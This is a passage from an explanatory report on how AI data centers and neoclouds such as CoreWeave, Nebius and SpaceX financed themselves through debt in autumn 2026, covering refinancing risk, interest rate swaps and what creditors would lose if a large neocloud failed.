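The tenant pays the same rent in every row. At 10%, the developer has to put in more equity, borrow the shortfall from a lender willing to take more risk, or ask its existing lenders for more time. If it can't do any of these, it could lose the building even though nothing is wrong with it.

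A GPU loan that the customer's payments fully repay doesn't need to be refinanced. But the neocloud still needs new loans to buy chips for its next contracts, and if lenders stop lending, it may be unable to deliver computing it has already sold.

### How credit tightened in autumn 2026

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point on September 16 (Irwin, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, 2026). The increase was the first in three years, passed 12 to 0, and brought the range to 3.75% to 4% (Rogers, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*, 2026). The Fed left the range unchanged on October 28, though two of the 12 voters wanted another increase (EconoTimes, *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase*, 2026).

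Junk bond investors also wanted better terms. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to offer them big concessions, The Information reported in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. According to a summary of that article by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875% coupon, and promised to repay principal in instalments so that it would have less to refinance when the bonds matured.

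Meta's credit is excellent, so investors probably worried about whether CleanSpark could finish the building. According to Morgan Stanley data in the same summary, all four high-yield data center deals since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten in the year before.

华尔街见闻 reports that some banks also became more cautious, including Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, which had all helped lead loans for Oracle's data centers. Oracle had just sent the developer of its New Mexico site a force majeure notice, claiming that a late power supply excused or postponed its obligations. People familiar with the $18 billion loan said Oracle would owe rent even without power, but one banker thought the dispute might lead some banks to demand stronger protection.

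Hyperscalers were competing with miners for the same money. They had sold almost $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, and the spread on their debt had risen by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for the wider investment-grade market. Investors who can earn more on hyperscalers' bonds have less reason to buy miners' bonds.

By late October 2026, developers and neoclouds had raised $37 billion through junk bonds for US data centers, more than four times the 2025 total, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026). Yields had reached double digits, and the debt of riskier AI companies was falling in price.

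On October 25, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He expected most of the 200 or more neoclouds to fail or merge, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*. Musk isn't a neutral observer, since SpaceX also rents out computing. "Almost entirely" was also too strong, because several AI companies did borrow that autumn:

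| Company | Amount | Terms | What lenders relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | $1.0 billion | Fixed 6.78% | Two investment-grade customers |
| CleanSpark | $2.3 billion | 7.875%, sold at a discount | Meta as the data center's user |
| Nebius | $3.5 billion | 364 days, 2.75 to 3.50 points over SOFR | Pledged assets and a later refinancing |
| SpaceX | $40 billion | Not public | Its own credit rating and other businesses |

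Companies with a strong customer, pledged assets or a large business outside AI could still borrow, but those relying only on their own prospects had much more trouble. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave ruled out such debt in November, although its quarterly revenue had risen 168% to $3.66 billion. Only three months earlier, in CoreWeave's announcement of DDTL 5.5, its co-founder Brannin McBee had said that lenders were "now comfortable financing shorter-dated contracts".

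*Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) gives a milder explanation for the quiet junk market, that sales were on hold until after the midterm elections in early November. The elections may explain some of the pause, but sales didn't resume until a month after the vote.

### Nebius's bridge and SpaceX's $40 billion

In October, Nebius took out a bridge loan of up to $3.5 billion from Citi. The interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points over SOFR and rises to at most 3.50, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). The rate increases every 90 days, and the loan is due on October 16, 2027, according to Sean's *Bridge Facility, Explained* (2026).

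Having to repay $3.5 billion on a single day puts more pressure on Nebius than the rising rate does. If Nebius borrowed the full amount on the first day and the rate rose in three equal steps, the increases would cost it only about $13 million over the year. Its July loan was cheaper and lasts until 2030, but working GPUs and an investment-grade customer backed that loan. Nebius intends to spend the Citi money on developing data centers and buying GPUs, so it has a year to turn much of that money into assets long-term lenders will accept.

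Nebius agreed to exchange $800 million of older convertible notes for about 15.8 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Citi Credit Access While Convertible Notes Preserve Dilution Risk* (2026). Those shares were worth about $2.5 billion at the closing price on October 22. Repaying lenders in shares works well when the share price has risen that far, but it would probably not help a neocloud in trouble.

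SpaceX had far more choice. Musk said most of its $40 billion of debt was callable, which means SpaceX can repay it early if rates fall. He said the money would buy GPUs arriving in the first half of 2027. The *Financial Times* had earlier reported a package of about that size, led by Apollo, with $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. Stanciuc notes that Musk didn't confirm it was the same deal.

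Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, places SpaceX between mature technology companies such as Google and startups such as OpenAI. Its revenue fits that description, with AI bringing in $7.56 billion of the $14.58 billion total in the third quarter. At that rate, its other businesses bring in about $28 billion a year, while repaying $40 billion over five years at 6% would cost about $9.5 billion a year. SpaceX needs much of that other revenue for rockets and satellites, but a neocloud usually has no revenue outside AI.

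### Early December

The junk bond market was starting to reopen in early December. Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note, reports that TeraWulf launched a $5.25 billion sale of five-year bonds on December 7 for Anthropic's data center in Kentucky, and that Applied Digital, another developer, launched a $1.49 billion sale. Applied Digital planned to use some of the money to repay a bridge loan dated November 20, which will have lasted less than a month if the sale succeeds.

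TeraWulf's bonds also solve one refinancing problem but create another. TeraWulf expects Google's support for the rent to end around 2028, once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. The bonds fall due about three years after that. Even if TeraWulf had no running costs and used three full years of rent to pay 7.75% interest and reduce the principal, it would still owe about $3.6 billion. The lenders who refinance that debt would have to rely on Anthropic to pay the rent without Google's support.

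Forecasters did not expect building to return to its old pace after the reopening. Ad Valorem reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' 2027–2030 capital spending by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. Its reasons included expensive debt and delays with power and permits.

Interest rates were also likely to rise again. Market prices on December 4 implied a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point increase on December 9 and a 5.4% chance of a half-point increase, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026).

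### What a rate rise costs, and how a swap helps

When the Fed raises its policy rate, SOFR normally follows within days, and so does the interest on a floating-rate loan. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* says the September increase has drawn new attention to these loans. But the effect is fairly small for a loan that amortizes quickly. A quarter-point increase on the $800 million GPU loan in the earlier example would add $2 million to the first year's payments of $190 million and lower coverage from 1.26 to 1.25.

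Changes in the spread have mattered more. The spread on DDTL 5.5 rose by at least four times as much while banks were selling the loan.

A borrower can protect itself against a rise in SOFR with an interest rate swap. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate on a set amount, and the bank pays it SOFR on the same amount. The SOFR it receives cancels out the SOFR it owes its lenders, so it ends up paying the fixed rate plus the spread.

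CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 requires such hedges. The company must hedge at least 95% of the floating-rate debt it expects to have under the loan, according to CoreWeave's first-quarter filing. Suppose it has borrowed the full $4.5 billion of floating-rate debt, at 2.25 points over SOFR, and swaps 95% of it at a fixed rate of 4%, an invented figure. Its yearly interest would be:

| SOFR | Interest on the loan | Swap payment | Total cost |
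|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $236 million | CoreWeave pays $43 million | $279 million |
| 4% | $281 million | None | $281 million |
| 5% | $326 million | CoreWeave receives $43 million | $284 million |
| 6% | $371 million | CoreWeave receives $86 million | $286 million |

Without the swap, the cost would vary by $135 million across these rows. With it, the cost varies by only $7 million.

However, the filing sets the deadline for these hedges at some time after the draw period ends, which could be as late as June 2027, so CoreWeave might carry some floating-rate debt unhedged until then. If the SPV defaults after rates have fallen, it may also owe the bank money for ending a swap early. Swaps on existing loans also don't lower the cost of new ones.

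### What falls due by 2030

CoreWeave publishes the most detailed repayment schedule of any neocloud. The second column below shows the principal it owed at the end of March 2026, so it excludes later borrowing. The next columns list some other large debts and the customer contracts that could end in each year. The date for the Oracle loans is an estimate.

| Year | CoreWeave's principal | Other debt | Customer contracts |
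|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, from April | $6.1 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $5.7 billion | Nebius's bridge loan, up to $3.5 billion | The first of those signed in 2023 and 2024 |
| 2028 | $3.8 billion | – | Those behind DDTL 1.0, from March |
| 2029 | $2.9 billion | About $56 billion of four-year loans for Oracle's sites | Anthropic's at Colossus, in May; the average one behind DDTL 5.5, late in the year |
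| 2030 | $2.3 billion | TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of New York notes; Nebius's $775 million loan; many securitizations from 2025 | Those behind DDTL 2.0 and 3.0, from August |

Another $4.4 billion of CoreWeave's March debt falls due after 2030, almost all of it from two note issues that mature in 2031. A single note issue maturing in June 2030 accounts for $2.0 billion of the debt due that year. By then CoreWeave should have repaid nearly all of the GPU debt it had in March, but the principal on each note issue falls due all at once. CoreWeave will have to repay or refinance $6.3 billion of notes between June 2030 and December 2031, unless holders of the convertible notes choose shares instead.

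CoreWeave's interest bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). A year of interest at that rate, plus the $5.7 billion of principal due in 2027, comes to about $9 billion, or 62% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Revenue should keep growing, but the debt will grow too.

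Growth has not yet reduced the share of revenue that goes to interest. Interest expense was about 23% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about the same share as a year earlier, when it was $311 million (Fortune, 2025).

The contracts that end first are more worrying than the debts that fall due first. A loan can be repaid by the time its contract ends, leaving no one exposed, but a landlord or noteholder who expects payments after 2027 depends on how much old chips can still earn.

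### Who holds the debt

Nobody publishes a full list of who has lent to AI data centers. The known amounts overlap, and some count loans when banks make them rather than where they end up, so they can't be added together:

| Lender | Known amounts |
|---|---|
| Banks | Led $56 billion of loans for three Oracle sites and $7.1 billion for the first Stargate site |
| Private credit funds | More than $200 billion of loans to AI companies |
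| Bond funds | About $28 billion at Pimco alone, from Meta's and Oracle's deals; many of the $37 billion of junk bonds |
| Insurers | No public total; they buy long notes and some investment-grade GPU loans |
| Buyers of securitizations | $61 billion of data center bonds outstanding |

Banks try to sell much of what they lend, but they can be left holding the debt when investors lose interest, as happened to JPMorgan with some of Oracle's Stargate debt in January.

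GPU loans have been moving to a wider group of investors. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion delayed-draw term loan, DDTL 5.0, was the first GPU loan offered in the public loan market, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Trading spreads the risk and gives everyone a price they can follow, but it also makes it harder to know who would lose money in a default.

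Some of the largest creditors are equipment manufacturers and customers rather than conventional lenders. At the end of March, CoreWeave owed manufacturers $4.7 billion for hardware they had financed, almost a fifth of its debt. Its customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in, and Global Data Center Hub reports that $9 billion of prepayments are expected. Landlords are also heavily exposed to CoreWeave, which in November 2025 had $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases that would start by 2028, according to Fortune.

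### If a large neocloud failed

CoreWeave's accounts show who would lose money, though nothing suggests that it is about to fail. At the end of March 2026 it owed:

| Creditor | Amount | What they could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders to its GPU SPVs | $11.8 billion | Chips and customer contracts, plus CoreWeave's guarantee on some loans |
| Holders of senior and convertible notes | $6.3 billion | Mostly what other creditors leave |
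| Equipment and software sellers | $5.0 billion | Depends on each agreement |
| Banks behind its credit line | $1.5 billion | Certain pledged assets |
| Magnetar | $0.3 billion | Depends on the agreement |

Shareholders would lose first. The SPVs' lenders would then hold back the surplus cash that had been going to CoreWeave, and the noteholders would lose the income they had been counting on. If Meta and Microsoft still wanted the computing and someone kept the clusters running, the GPU lenders might lose very little.

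If the GPU lenders lost 15% of their money and everyone else in the table lost 70%, the total loss would be about $11 billion, including less than $2 billion for the GPU lenders. That would be one of the largest corporate failures in years, but bond funds, equipment makers and a few banks could probably absorb the losses.

Landlords would be affected next. A bankrupt tenant can abandon a lease, and US law generally limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one to three years' worth, depending on the time left on the lease. A landlord that borrowed against 15 years of CoreWeave's rent would have to find another tenant quickly or default on its own debt, and its lenders might never have considered themselves lenders to a neocloud.

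Customers would also have a claim, since they had paid for computing in advance. A customer still using a cluster might deduct what it was owed from its future payments, and the SPV's lenders would then share the loss.

### Would the losses spread?

GPU loans are paid down quickly, so the lenders' possible loss gets smaller every month, which isn't true of an ordinary five-year bond. CoreWeave's balance on DDTL 2.0, for example, fell from $5.0 billion to $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, CoreWeave would repay the loan by early 2028, more than two years before it matures.

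DDTL 1.0 is less reassuring. In March 2026 CoreWeave still owed $1.4 billion of the original $2.3 billion, after paying off $115 million in the previous three months. At that rate, it would still owe about $520 million when the loan matures in March 2028. The H100s securing the loan will be more than four years old by then.

Amortization makes each loan safer, but the industry's total exposure can still grow if borrowers take on new debt faster than they repay the old. CoreWeave's total debt rose by $3.5 billion in three months in early 2026, even as it paid down its older loans.

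Strong customers are the other main defense. If one badly run neocloud fails, a hyperscaler that rents its clusters can keep paying for them with income from other businesses. That doesn't help much if the customer is an AI lab that is itself borrowing or raising equity to pay its bills, or if the neocloud can't deliver.

The way lenders fund themselves also matters. A bank's depositors can leave in a day, while private credit funds usually lock up their investors' money for years and insurers owe most of theirs far in the future. But the funds often borrow from banks too. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of loans, paid for with $6 billion from investors and $4 billion from a bank:

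| What fails | Fund's loss | Share of investors' money | Loans left to cover the bank's $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neocloud with 5% of the loans, half of it lost | $250 million | 4% | $9.75 billion |
| AI borrowers with 40% of the loans, half of it lost | $2 billion | 33% | $8 billion |

The bank gets its money back in both cases, so a chain of bank failures seems unlikely unless funds have borrowed much more than this. But private credit funds might still all pull back together, as the BIS economists worry. After losing a third of its investors' money, the fund in the second row would probably stop lending to data centers, and its bank might cut its credit line. Developers with sound tenants would then have trouble replacing their construction loans, and some would default because of losses on unrelated projects.
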